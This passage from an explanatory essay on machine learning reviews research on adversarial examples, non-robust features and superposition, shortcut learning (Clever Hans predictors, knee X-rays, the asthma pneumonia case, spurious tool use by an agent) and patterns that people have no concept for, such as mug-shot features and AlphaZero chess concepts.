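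The reasoning is short enough to follow with those numbers. In 5% of ordinary cases, the strong feature is wrong and the weak ones point the other way. A classifier that makes mistakes in only 1% of all cases can be wrong in at most a fifth of these, so it must side with the weak features at least four times out of five. Under attack, the strong feature is right in 95% of cases while the shifted weak ones point the wrong way. To the classifier, these inputs look exactly like ordinary members of the other class whose strong feature happens to be wrong. It therefore sides with the weak features again, at least four times out of five, and is right in at most a fifth of the 95%, which is 19% of all cases. (If it makes some of its ordinary mistakes elsewhere, the total comes out lower still.)

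A classifier that used only the strong feature would be right 95% of the time, with or without an attacker. In this model, the last few points of accuracy come entirely from the fragile clues. Tsipras and colleagues suggest that something similar may help explain why networks beat people on some benchmarks.

The theorem is about an invented data set, and it doesn't show that real pictures have the same property. No classifier can be both very accurate and robust on that data, whereas people seem to come close to being both when they classify photographs of animals. Tsipras and colleagues accept that such classifiers may exist for real benchmarks, but argue that networks may rely on brittle features anyway. Ilyas and colleagues describe a different invented data set on which a classifier can be both perfectly accurate and perfectly robust, but ordinary training still finds a fragile solution.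 *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) concludes that the trade-off isn't intrinsic to image classification, because nearly identical pictures from different classes are too rare to show up in the test sets.

Another objection, from *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018), is that the shifted inputs in the model aren't proper adversarial examples. With the numbers above, a typical shifted input is over three million times more likely to have come from the other class, even though the strong feature matches the original label. An ideal statistician would therefore choose the other class unless they knew the input's history. But people keep the original label for an altered photograph of a dog because they can still see the dog. So calling the network's answer wrong depends on taking human perception as the standard.

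### Green, grue and lens flares

That raises the question of why properties that people recognise should have any special standing. Buckner connects this question with a puzzle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Call a thing "grue" if it is green before some future date or blue after it. Every emerald examined so far has been grue as well as green. The evidence therefore fits "all emeralds are grue" just as well as "all emeralds are green", but nobody expects emeralds to be blue after that date. The date in its definition doesn't rule "grue" out, because someone who grew up with "grue" and its opposite "bleen" would also need a date to define "green", as grue before it and bleen afterwards. Goodman concluded that people prefer "green" only because it is entrenched in the way they classify things.

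W. V. Quine gave the more comforting answer that evolution shaped people to notice properties that helped their ancestors survive, so properties that seem natural are a reasonable place to start. Buckner points out that this justifies trusting "green" but doesn't rule out other properties that would work as well. Quine's argument also covers only the kinds of problem that human ancestors faced, which didn't include predicting how proteins fold.

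Non-robust features have a better record than "grue". Until the date arrives, "grue" and "green" give the same predictions, so no test can separate them. Non-robust features have already helped networks classify new, unaltered pictures, so human-recognisable properties aren't the only ones that carry over to new cases. One can still defend relying on recognisable properties because people can check them and notice when they change, which they can't do with a faint pattern that a tiny alteration reverses.

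But a feature can be useful without being a property of the thing in the picture. Buckner argues that the choice between signal and noise leaves out a third possibility, the artefact. A viewer can tell from a lens flare where the light was and how bright, but the flare's shape and colour come partly from the lens. While living in Germany, Buckner used to cycle through a forest where flickering sunlight reliably set off a visual migraine, and had such migraines nowhere else in the country. The migraine's jagged shimmer was therefore a perfect sign of being in that forest, even though it wasn't part of the forest.

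Non-robust features might be useful by-products of how networks process pictures, or they might be real properties that people cannot perceive. Some birds have an extra type of colour receptor and can see contrasts in plumage that looks plain to humans. Buckner doesn't choose between these possibilities, and adds that what counts as an artefact depends on the purpose. Lens flares can be artefacts, for example, but the director J. J. Abrams deliberately filled a *Star Trek* film with them.

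Buckner suggests two tests. If very different learning methods all find the same feature, it is less likely to be an artefact of one of them. If changing the feature changes other things in the world, it is probably real. Treating the migraine, by contrast, would not affect the forest.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) ran something close to the first test in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*. They made one set of pictures containing only robust features and another containing only non-robust ones, taking both kinds of feature from networks trained on labels. They then trained networks on each set in four ways, three of which don't use labels (in one, the network learns to fill in missing patches of a picture). They scored each method by dividing the resulting accuracy by the accuracy from training on ordinary pictures. On CIFAR-10, the lowest of the four scores was 0.79 for robust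 features and 0.31 for non-robust ones. On a collection with more classes, the lowest scores were 0.67 and 0.13.

Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features aren't really useful outside the kind of training that produced them. This is evidence that the features are artefacts in Buckner's sense, but it isn't conclusive. A faint pattern might distinguish cats from dogs but be of little use for filling in missing patches, so a network trained to fill in patches need not learn it. Ilyas and colleagues also found evidence against the artefact view. They trained networks of five designs on the mislabelled-looking pictures, and all five learned to classify ordinary ones. But all five were trained with labels, so the experiment varied the network design but didn't vary the kind of training.

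### How people respond to altered pictures

All this assumes that people cannot see the features, an assumption psychologists have tested. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, showed people pictures that had fooled neural networks and asked them to guess the network's label from a set of options. In eight experiments with five sets of pictures, people picked the network's label more often than the alternatives.

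*What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (2020) disputes how much this means. It found that agreement between people and networks was weak and varied widely across people and pictures. Participants seemed to be making educated guesses from superficial features such as colour, helped by the short list of options. Agreement fell to near chance when the researchers controlled for this and for the choice of pictures. Many of the pictures in this debate were also visible nonsense patterns rather than photographs with imperceptible changes, and guessing a machine's label for such a pattern is a different task from perceiving a feature hidden in a photograph.

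Buckner describes a 2018 experiment in which Elsayed and colleagues altered a photograph of a cat so that people who saw it only briefly often took it for a dog. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) report, as their title puts it, that *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*. Human vision may therefore pick up some of the features the networks use. If so, those features aren't purely artefacts of artificial networks, unless brains produce the same artefacts.

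A decision based on such a feature could still be strange. A faint texture in a scan might make a radiologist lean slightly towards "tumour", but they can't recognise the texture as a reason if they aren't aware of it.

### Patterns in the pictures or crowding in the network

Since 2025, researchers have developed another explanation of adversarial examples, based on how networks store features. A layer with 20 units could keep 20 features separate. But most features are absent from most pictures, so the network can store many more if they overlap a little, which is called superposition. This overlap causes interference, meaning that when one feature becomes active, every feature that overlaps with it also becomes slightly active.

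Each feature i has a direction v_i in the layer and a strength a_i. The network's reading of feature j is a_j plus the sum of a_i(v_i·v_j) over all the other features. Suppose 200 unrelated features each have an overlap (v_i·v_j) of 0.05 with "cat". An attacker who raises the strength of each by 0.1 adds 200 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 1 to the reading for "cat" without making the picture more catlike. The small changes add up in the same way as the 10,000 weak clues.

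Which explanation is right affects how strange ordinary decisions are. If Ilyas and colleagues are right, a classifier that correctly recognises a cat may be relying on something in the photograph that people cannot see. If superposition is the full explanation, the classifier might be relying on ears and whiskers, and the odd patterns would matter only when an attacker exploited the overlaps.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested the idea on toy networks that had to store 100 features in 20 units. More superposition made the networks easier to attack, and training them to resist attacks reduced the superposition. In a real image classifier they could test only the second effect, and only with an indirect measure, which gave the result they expected. They also suggest, without testing it, that a new network can learn from the mislabelled-looking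 training set because the alterations contain interfering combinations of useful features.

In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) used the overlaps between features in toy networks to predict attacks in detail. The most effective alteration they calculated closely matched the one that an attack program found. When every class had its own dimension, all 1,000 attempted attacks failed. They also explain why one alteration can fool several networks. When the training data strongly constrained how features were arranged, separately trained networks ended up with similar overlaps, and 98% of attacks on one worked on another, compared with 5% when the data were unconstrained.

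Stevinson and colleagues then narrowed the layer before the final scores in real image classifiers. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, the correlation between the predicted and actual patterns of attack was 0.89 when that layer had two dimensions, but only 0.16 when it had ten. They conclude that superposition is sufficient to make a network vulnerable but not necessary.

The two explanations may be compatible. In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) gave a toy network 30 strong features and 70 faint ones. Training the network to resist attacks made it drop exactly the 70 faint ones, so it had fewer features to represent. But the network only had to reproduce its input, and Elimadi had built the faint features to be easy to disrupt, so it is unclear whether real classifiers do the same.

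Some attacks seem to involve no shared features. Crawford and colleagues trained four extra copies of a CIFAR-10 classifier from different random starting points to check whether pictures that fooled the original also changed the copies' answers. If the copies barely reacted, they attributed the attack to a quirk of the original network. When an attacker could change each colour value by 1 step out of 255, 64% of successful attacks were quirks by this measure. The share fell to about 15% at 5 steps and 0.2% at 8 steps. Ilyas and colleagues had allowed for such cases in 2019.

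Crawford and colleagues think the remaining attacks exploit predictive features of the data. But if separately trained networks also share their overlaps, as Stevinson and colleagues found, attacks that work on all the copies could come from superposition instead. There is good evidence that useful non-robust features exist, but it is still unclear how much of a normal classifier's vulnerability comes from them and how much comes from superposition. Separating the two would require changing how tightly a full-size classifier packs its features while keeping the pictures the same. Gorton and Lewis had no way to do that, and Stevinson and colleagues did it mainly for the last layer before the scores.

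## Right answers that rest on the wrong cue

A model can also be right because it relies on a cue that anyone can see but that has little to do with the question. Researchers often name this after Clever Hans, a horse in Berlin who seemed to do arithmetic in the early 1900s by tapping out answers with his hoof. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes Pfungst's 1911 explanation that Hans was reading small cues in the questioner's posture. When the questioner didn't know the answer, Hans got it wrong. He also failed when he couldn't see the questioner's face, according to *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024).

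### Horses with a source tag

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, found much the same thing in a program that recognised horses. They compared two image classifiers, a neural network and an older kind of model called a Fisher vector classifier. Both were trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of 9,963 photographs, and both did very well on horses in held-out pictures.

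The researchers then computed heatmaps, which divide a classifier's score among the pixels to show where it came from. The network's heatmap highlighted the horse and rider, while the older classifier's highlighted the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse pictures had a source tag, a small line of text. Cutting out the tag greatly lowered the older classifier's score for "horse" but hardly affected the network's. When the researchers pasted the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari, the older classifier changed its answer from "car" to "horse". The organisers and entrants of the competition that used these pictures had missed the tags for years, according to *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019).

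The network also relied on a wrong cue. It accepted only square pictures, so the researchers had padded the edges of the others. In pictures of aeroplanes this padding was mostly plain blue, and the network learned to treat it as a sign of an aeroplane. Lapuschkin and colleagues missed this when they looked through the heatmaps themselves, and found it only with a program that sorted the heatmaps into groups.

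### What makes a feature a shortcut

The source tag is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the answer in training data but stops doing so when conditions change. Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection*, give a stricter definition. They split the input into a core feature c and a spurious feature s, and call the answer y. Two conditions must hold:

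- In training, s carries information about y that c lacks, so P(y | c, s) differs from P(y | c).
- In deployment, when people use the model, s carries no such information, so P(y | c, s) = P(y | c).

Suppose again that the promotion in the rich suburb explains the felt-pad lender's pattern, and that income is the core feature. In the old records, buyers defaulted less often than other people with the same income because they had savings. The next year the store sells felt pads everywhere, and buyers default just as often as other people with the same income. The model's unchanged weight on felt pads is now a shortcut, but it would not have been one if the promotion had continued.

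Whether a feature is a shortcut depends on the conditions of use as well as on the model. For example, Lapuschkin and colleagues studied a network that played a pinball video game. It scored endlessly by nudging the virtual table and ignored the flippers. This strategy would stop working if an update to the game prevented it, and a real pinball machine would probably shut down after a few hard shoves.

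Researchers don't all use "shortcut" this way. In *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, Li, Gai and Zhang (2026) note that some count any feature whose link to the answer isn't causal, while others count features that tiny changes can reverse, such as the non-robust features in photographs. Under the causal definition, felt pads were always a shortcut, since buying them never made anyone repay a loan. The causal definition seems too broad for a lender, who can predict well from a non-causal pattern as long as it lasts.

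### Why training finds the easy cue first

Models learn cues that add information because training favours any feature that reduces error. A model may also learn a cue that adds no information, just because it is easier to learn. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) proves this for a simple case.

Each input is a list of d numbers, all +1 or −1. The label is +1 if the first two numbers differ and −1 if they are the same, a rule known as exclusive or, or XOR. The third number equals the label in most cases and is its opposite in a share λ of them. The rest are noise. If λ is 0.1, the third number is right 90% of the time, while the first two together are always right. (Strictly, the third number fails the first condition above, since the first two already settle the label. It is still a shortcut in the looser sense.)

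The first and second numbers each match the label only half the time, so they help only when the network combines them in the right way. The third number helps by itself, since its average product with the label is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8.

The proof concerns a small network trained by stochastic gradient descent, the lender's method of repeated small corrections, with a fresh random batch of examples at each step. In a very short first phase, each unit's weight on the third number takes the sign that pushes the output the right way. That weight then grows exponentially, because each correction is roughly proportional to the weight's current size. The weights on the useful combination of the first two numbers grow in a similar way, but from a starting point smaller by a factor of about √d, which is 10 for a list of 100 numbers.

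The last phase takes up most of the training. The network is now right whenever the third number is right. Each example's correction is weighted by 1/(1 + e^γ), where γ measures how confidently right the network is on that example. The weight is 0.5 when γ is 0 but less than 0.01 when γ is 5. The common cases therefore almost stop producing corrections, and the exceptions are too rare to add much, so the network barely learns the real rule. As d grows, its accuracy approaches 100% where the cue is right and 0% where it is wrong. This happens even with about as much training as the network would need to learn XOR without the cue.

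The theorem applies only when the share of exceptions shrinks towards zero as the inputs get longer. When the share stays fixed, LaBonte and Muthukumar's simulations suggest that the network can learn the real rule later, though it doesn't forget the cue. Li, Gai and Zhang saw something similar when they trained a network to separate red and green handwritten digits below five from the rest. The network quickly learned to use colour, and only later did it rely mainly on the digits themselves.

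The two papers reach different conclusions about the long run, but they assume different conditions. Li, Gai and Zhang's theory implies that training on small random batches favours the core feature, assuming that the network already has separate parts for the two features. LaBonte and Muthukumar prove that the shortcut can dominate with random batches, but their proof needs very large batches, which behave more like the full data set. In both papers, the network learns the shortcut first. How long the shortcut lasts seems to depend on how rare the exceptions are and how noisy the training is.

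### Knee X-rays and beer

In a study published in 2024, Brandon Hill and two colleagues deliberately gave networks a task that should have been impossible, predicting from knee X-rays whether patients avoided beer or refried beans. They used more than 25,000 X-rays, according to Popular Science's *AI thought knee X-rays could tell if you drink beer*. Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer*, an announcement from the researchers' own institution, describes the networks' accuracy as surprising, while *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism* calls it moderate.

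Eating beans has no known effect on the knee, and the researchers found that the networks relied on cues such as differences in X-ray equipment and markers of the clinical site. Diets probably vary from place to place, so a network that can tell where an X-ray was taken has a clue to what the patient eats. The networks could also learn to predict the year an X-ray was taken. Attempts to remove these cues had little success, because a network that couldn't use one would, as Hill put it, "instead learn another it previously ignored".

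An ordinary held-out test wouldn't have revealed the problem, because X-rays from the same clinics contain the same cues. The absurdity of the task exposed it. If the researchers had instead claimed that knee X-rays predict heart disease, the same cues might have produced the same accuracy, and many readers would have believed them.

### An agent that searches for no reason

Shortcuts can also affect the steps a system takes to reach an answer. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied a language model agent that could search the web or run code. They trained it on 500 factual questions, for which searching helps, and 500 maths problems, for which code helps. In one version, every factual question began with a line that looked like a reference to a web index but had no bearing on whether a search was necessary.

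The researchers then gave the agent school-level maths problems, each with and without the line:

| Agent | Searched, with the line | Searched, without it |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Trained without the line | 1.5% | 0.1% |
| Trained with the line on factual questions | 40.1% | 0.9% |
| Same, with a penalty for unnecessary tool use | 0.2% | 0.2% |

The third agent got 83.0% of the problems right with the line and 84.4% without it. Someone who checked only the answers would hardly have noticed, because an agent can run a pointless search, ignore the result and still solve the problem. Training rewarded only the final answer, so it had the same limitation. For the penalty in the last row, a second language model judged whether each search or piece of code was necessary.

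The researchers also used a cue that told the agent how to format its answer, and varied the share of training questions carrying it that were factual. At 80%, the cue raised the search rate on harder maths problems by 11.7 percentage points, but at 70% it had no effect. Adding cues that suggested code to the maths problems didn't produce a comparable habit of running code. Yang and colleagues think this is because the agent got much better at factual questions during training but hardly improved at maths, so it had no well-learned use of code for a cue to trigger. That explanation is plausible but not well established, since they planted all the cues themselves and ran each version once, on one fairly small model.

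### The asthma patients

These cues would all fail if somebody moved the tag, changed clinics or left out the line. A pattern in medical records from the 1990s is harder to classify. A US project was comparing ways to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. One system produced readable rules, including one that said patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying.

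Doctors consider asthma a serious danger in pneumonia, but they said the pattern linking it to lower risk was probably real, according to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*. Hospitals probably admitted pneumonia patients with asthma at once, perhaps straight to intensive care. People with asthma may also notice breathing trouble sooner and get help earlier.

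In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), Caruana, Lou and colleagues explain that neural networks were the project's most accurate models, but the project used a simpler formula instead. Its researchers knew how to fix the asthma problem, but they worried that the networks might contain similar patterns they couldn't see. For example, pregnant women might also have survived more often because they got more care. Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a new model on the records of 14,199 patients from the project, 1,542 (10.9%) of whom had died. It found the asthma pattern again.

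The pattern is useful for predicting deaths under current care but dangerous for deciding whom to send home. Suppose that 1,000 patients with asthma all get intensive care and 60 of them die, but 200 would have died at home (these numbers are invented). A model that puts their risk of death at 6% is right about the records, and it will be right about next year's patients if doctors keep treating them the same way. But a hospital that sends home everyone with a risk below 8% needs to know these patients' risk at home, which is 20%. If it relied on the model's 6% instead, it would send all 1,000 home, and 140 more of them would die.

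Asthma isn't a shortcut in the strict sense, because it keeps predicting a lower risk as long as doctors don't change how they treat these patients. Once the hospital acts on the model, asthma predicts a higher risk instead. So a pattern can be predictive and stable and still be the wrong reason for a particular decision. Knowing about the intensive care makes the prediction less puzzling, but it isn't a reason to send these patients home.

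Caruana and colleagues could repair their model because it shows each feature's contribution as a separate graph. They could delete the asthma graph or redraw it so that asthma raises the predicted risk. Deleting it would stop asthma from lowering the prediction but wouldn't add the extra risk that doctors expect. Redrawing it takes medical knowledge, because the records don't show what would have happened to these patients without the special care, and withholding care to find out would usually be unethical.

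### How a reviewer can look for a shortcut

Pfungst changed the situation so that the cue no longer went with the answer. Tanaka and colleagues did the same with a model that predicts which of two search programs will do better at finding the lowest point of a mathematical function. Both programs only compare values to see which is lower, so stretching the scale unevenly while keeping the values in the same order doesn't affect them and shouldn't affect the predictions. But the model's R², a measure of how well its predictions match the results, fell from 0.85 to 0.23 on the stretched functions. A model that used only the ranks of the values scored 0.66 on both the original and the stretched functions, so an ordinary held-out test would have favoured the worse model.

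A test like this can show that a model relies on something it shouldn't without showing what that is. If a reviewer already suspects a particular cue, they can remove it, leave everything else alone and see whether the output changes. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) automated this for BERT and RoBERTa, two language models trained to say whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. One pattern in the training data was that sentence pairs containing "never" were more likely to be contradictions. The researchers used one language model to propose such patterns and kept ten that were strongly associated with a label. They then had a language model rewrite sentences to remove each pattern without changing the right answer.

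Removing the pattern lowered the probability of the associated label for nine of the ten patterns in BERT, but for only six in RoBERTa. One pattern, "always" or "every" in the first sentence with "never" or "no" in the second, was very strongly associated with contradiction, yet neither model relied on it. So finding a suspicious correlation in the training data doesn't show that a model uses it. The edits were imperfect, since six of the 100 checked had changed which answer was correct, and removing one pattern can also alter other things in the sentence.

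In medical imaging, *RoentMod* groups the usual methods for finding shortcuts into heatmaps, tests for specific shortcuts, and edited images. Heatmaps can help identify possible shortcuts, such as the source tag, but they show only which parts of an image contributed to a classifier's score, not what the classifier responded to in those parts. In the study that used knee X-rays to predict whether patients ate beans, heatmaps could highlight parts of the knee unrelated to diet.

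None of these methods would settle the asthma case. Removing asthma from a patient's record would confirm that the model uses it, which the researchers already knew. Records from another hospital would show the same pattern if that hospital also rushed asthma patients into intensive care. A reviewer would have to ask what happens to patients if the hospital acts on the prediction.

### Shortcuts that look sensible

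People investigated the asthma rule because it looked wrong, but reviewers who wait for something odd will miss many shortcuts. The same model predicted a lower risk for patients who had not been given a common lab test for blood urea nitrogen. This makes sense, because doctors tend not to order the test for people who look healthy. But the pattern is fragile, because it would disappear if a hospital began to test everyone.

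*Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026) describes a model that sorted chest X-rays into normal and abnormal partly by looking for wires, such as those of pacemakers and heart monitors. These wires are there because somebody already suspected a problem. A doctor might well agree that patients who have them are more likely to be ill, but they don't help detect an illness nobody has noticed. Chest drains can mislead a model in the same way. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) lists them among known shortcuts, along with the marks that surgeons draw on skin.

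Unlike the claim about knees and beer, a link between heavy drinking and the brain sounds plausible. Earlier research had found that brain scans could predict binge drinking in adolescents, and *ICON decomposition* (2026) tested whether the same was true of middle-aged and older people. The resulting network relied mainly on the person's sex.

Some odd patterns, however, have turned out to be sound. Strangeness is evidence of a shortcut only to the extent that shortcuts look strange more often than sound patterns do. Suppose a reviewer thinks a pattern has a 20% chance of being a shortcut, and that 60% of shortcuts and 50% of sound patterns look strange. Finding the pattern strange should then raise that estimate only to about 23%. None of these studies measured the real percentages.

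## Sound patterns for which people had no concept

A pattern can also seem odd, or go unnoticed, because people don't yet know enough to make sense of it. The networks that predicted beer drinking from knee X-rays had learned nothing about knees. An earlier project used knee X-rays to predict how much the knee hurts, which the image might really show.

### Pain that the standard grade missed

Radiologists usually grade knee arthritis on the Kellgren–Lawrence scale, which doctors developed decades ago in white British populations. In the United States, Black patients report much more knee pain than other patients whose X-rays get the same grade. Their extra pain might come from outside the knee, for example from stress. Or the scale might miss some of the damage, in which case they may need treatment on the knee itself.

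In 2021 a team of computer scientists, economists and health researchers published a test of these explanations. They trained a network on X-rays from 2,877 patients and tested it on 1,295 others. *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in pain research* describes how the network learned to predict the patients' own pain scores, along with 19 features that radiologists already assess. The pain scores were important because a network trained only to copy the radiologists' grades would have learned to miss whatever the radiologists miss.

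Black patients' pain was 10.6 points worse on a standard scale. Adjusting for the Kellgren–Lawrence grade reduced the gap to 9.7 points, so the grade accounted for 9% of it. Adjusting for the network's prediction instead reduced the gap to 6.1 points, so the prediction accounted for 43%. The prediction also accounted for more of the gaps by income (32%, compared with 16% for the grade) and education (30%, compared with 8%).

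A network could get such a result by working out a patient's race or clinic from the X-ray, so the team checked for shortcuts. The network predicted pain better than the grade did even within racial groups, and the team found no sign that it relied on image artefacts or on one recruitment site. When they retrained it without any Black patients, it accounted for 2.3 times as much of the racial gap as the grade did, compared with an average of 4.9 times for networks trained on equally large but diverse groups. This suggests that some useful signs are easier to learn from patients unlike those doctors designed the grade for.

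The team could not say what those signs are. A heatmap showed only which regions of a knee influenced the predictions. The grade and the features that radiologists commonly measure explained 73% of the variation in the network's predictions. The rest may include damage that nobody records, but some of it is probably noise. The predictions explained only 16% of the variation in pain, compared with 10% for the grade.

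Researchers can measure this pattern but have no name for it, and nobody can yet tell whether it is strange. If it turned out to be a small change in the bone, a doctor might immediately accept it as a reason to treat the knee. Using the network's score instead of the grade would raise the share of Black patients' knees that might qualify for surgery from 11% to 22%. The study could not test whether those patients would benefit.

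### Faces and jail

Ludwig and Mullainathan (2024), in *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation*, got further with naming such a pattern. They trained a network to predict, from the pixels of a mug shot alone, whether a judge would jail a defendant before trial. Judges are inconsistent, so much of the variation in their decisions is unpredictable, but the face accounted for between a quarter and nearly half of the predictable part. The detention rate was 20.4 percentage points higher among the quarter of defendants with the highest predictions than among the quarter with the lowest. The difference between people arrested for violent and non-violent crimes was only 4.8 points.

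Much of what the network detected was new. Age, gender, race, skin colour and facial traits that psychologists had already studied, such as apparent trustworthiness, together explained 22.3% of the variation in its predictions. Ludwig and Mullainathan also paid people to guess which defendants the judges would jail. These guesses were slightly better than chance, and the network's predictions remained informative after the researchers accounted for the guesses.

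To find out what else the network used, they had a program alter mug shots to raise or lower the predicted chance of detention as much as possible while changing little else. A pair of altered faces therefore differed mainly in features that affect the prediction, whereas two real faces also differ in many ways unrelated to detention. Participants saw such pairs, guessed which face had the higher predicted chance, and learned whether they were right. Their accuracy began only slightly above 50% and soon reached nearly 70%.

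The participants then described the difference in their own words, and many said that one face looked tidier. A separate group rated how well-groomed people looked in real mug shots, and these ratings correlated with the network's predictions. The researchers then made new pairs that didn't differ in grooming, and participants agreed on a second feature, a wider and puffier face, which the paper calls "heavy-faced".

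Ludwig and Mullainathan deliberately didn't interpret the altered faces themselves, because people can read almost any meaning into an ambiguous image. The executive who explained why people who install their own web browser stay longer in their jobs had no such safeguard. A description that many people produce independently, and that others can use to rate new faces, is much harder to dismiss than one person's explanation.

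Judges more often released defendants who looked well-groomed or heavy-faced. Detention rates differed by 5.5 percentage points between the best- and worst-groomed quarters, and by 7 points between the most and least heavy-faced. Both findings were new even to people working in a public defender's office and a legal aid society. But a correlation doesn't show that the faces influenced the judges. In a further experiment, participants played the judge and saw criminal records next to mug shots that the researchers had randomly altered. They were more likely to detain people who looked less groomed or less heavy-faced. Faces can therefore sway members of the public in an imaginary case, which makes an effect on judges more plausible. The experiment doesn't explain why a heavy face would help a defendant.

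### Whether a face is a reason

This network predicts what judges do rather than what defendants do, so the face can be a reason only in a limited sense. If the face influences judges, it helps explain why a defendant went to jail. But it probably isn't a motivating reason, since a judge who has never noticed the pattern could hardly have thought a heavy face counted in favour of release.

The law requires the decision to depend on the defendant's risk, so a face could be a normative reason only if it were evidence of risk. Ludwig and Mullainathan looked at whether differences in risk could explain the network's success, and tentatively concluded that the pattern probably reflects mistakes by the judges. If they are right, the pattern gives judges no reason to jail anyone. Even if grooming slightly predicted risk, a judge might refuse to use it, like the manager who won't pick job applicants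 by their taste in music.

Once named, the feature was still just as strange a basis for detention, but it moved from the first grade of strangeness to the second, since people can now see the feature but not why it should matter. Naming it also gave people something to object to. A program trained to copy these judges might well learn the same pattern, and it would do well on held-out decisions because the judges had made the same mistakes there.

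### Chess ideas that grandmasters could learn

People already had the concept of a wide face and lacked only the idea that judges respond to it. A program that plays a game better than any human might have concepts that people lack. Google DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without human games. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that the program's network still contains many human chess concepts.

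*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) looked for concepts that humans don't share. Before it moves, AlphaZero explores many possible continuations and picks the one with the best estimated result. The researchers compared each chosen continuation with worse ones. For every position, they recorded z, the list of numbers that one layer of the network produces. They then searched for a direction v such that v·z was at least as high at each step of the chosen continuation as at the same step of the worse one. They looked for a v with as few non-zero entries as possible.

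Suppose a layer had only three units, and at some step they read (0.2, 0.9, 0.4) on the chosen line and (0.3, 0.1, 0.4) on the worse one. The direction (0, 1, 0) gives 0.9 for the first and 0.1 for the second, so it might represent whatever makes the first line better. The layer that the researchers mainly used has 16,384 units, and the inequality had to hold over a whole sequence of moves. (If a plan works by avoiding something, the inequality is reversed.)

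*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the paper, tested the approach on concepts that already had labels. In that layer, the inequalities held in 99% of new cases for simple concepts about the pieces, 92% for a standard set of strategic ideas and 76% for concepts from Stockfish, another chess program.

Most directions found without labels were not useful for teaching. To test them, the researchers took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the final version's move in positions typical of a concept, trained it on some of those positions, and tested it on others. This removed 97.6% of the directions. The researchers then kept only directions that they could reconstruct better from the network's activity on AlphaZero's games than from its activity on human games, which removed 27.1% of the rest. About 17 of every 1,000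 directions would remain after both stages.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried puzzles based on 13 of the surviving concepts. They first solved some without help, then studied AlphaZero's continuations for those same puzzles, and finally tried new ones:

| Grandmaster | Solved before teaching | Solved after teaching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
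| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

In one puzzle, the grandmaster made the natural move of putting a bishop on e3. AlphaZero instead attacks from g5, which provokes Black into pushing a pawn to h6, and then retreats the bishop to e3. The pawn move weakens Black's king, although the detour looks like a waste of time. A few moves later, White can sacrifice the queen and come out ahead. The same sacrifice would lose if the pawn were still on h7. The grandmaster solved none of the first four puzzles, but solved two of four new ones after studying this concept.

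The grandmasters solved 13 of 52 puzzles before the teaching and 24 of 51 after it. They improved on eight concepts, stayed level on three and got worse on two, but with only about four puzzles per concept each time, the result for any single concept means little. The researchers acknowledge that the teaching may simply have encouraged the grandmasters to look for complicated, counterintuitive moves. When the researchers taught the earlier version of AlphaZero, they compared the results with training on random positions from AlphaZero's games. No group of grandmasters studied random positions, so the experiment can't show whether the grandmasters learned the concepts or learned to expect surprising moves.

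Nobody has named these concepts. Schut and colleagues describe the one behind the bishop puzzle as using tactical threats to achieve longer-term aims, but they admit that it isn't clear exactly what its examples have in common. They also link it to known concepts such as gaining space, which helps to place it but doesn't define it. A player who follows the bishop line to the end can still see why the pawn on h6 matters and accept that as a reason for the move, so a single decision can stop being strange even though the general concept behind it has no name.

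### Alien concepts and explanatory optimism

These cases leave open whether people could eventually understand every concept that a machine uses. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025), the first paper in the series *The Strange Science*, compares the concepts available to a machine with those available to a person. People could learn some of the machine's unfamiliar concepts with effort, translation or a good explanation. An alien concept is one that affects what the machine does but that nobody can effectively translate into human terms.

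Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the hopeful view the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. The strong form is that people with enough time and suitable aids can understand everything important for the behaviour of an intelligence that contains explanatory knowledge. The weak form is that they can understand most of it. Both forms apply only to intelligences within some "explanatory complexity class", which the paper leaves for others to define.

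Any general-purpose computer can run any other's programs, given enough time and memory. Perhaps, similarly, a mind that can understand some explanations can understand any explanation. But a person can carry out every step of a calculation without understanding it, as Lucie's bank could with her credit score.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain networks by their internal causes, needs at least the weak form of the principle to succeed. They don't argue that the principle is true, and the field's need for it is a good reason to investigate it but not to believe it. Even if the weak form is true, it would be little comfort to someone whose case depended on the part that nobody understands.

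### More properties than descriptions

*Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "xeno-representation" for a distinction that a language model represents and uses, but for which people currently have no adequate concept. The term is broader than "alien concept" because it includes distinctions for which people might later have a suitable concept.

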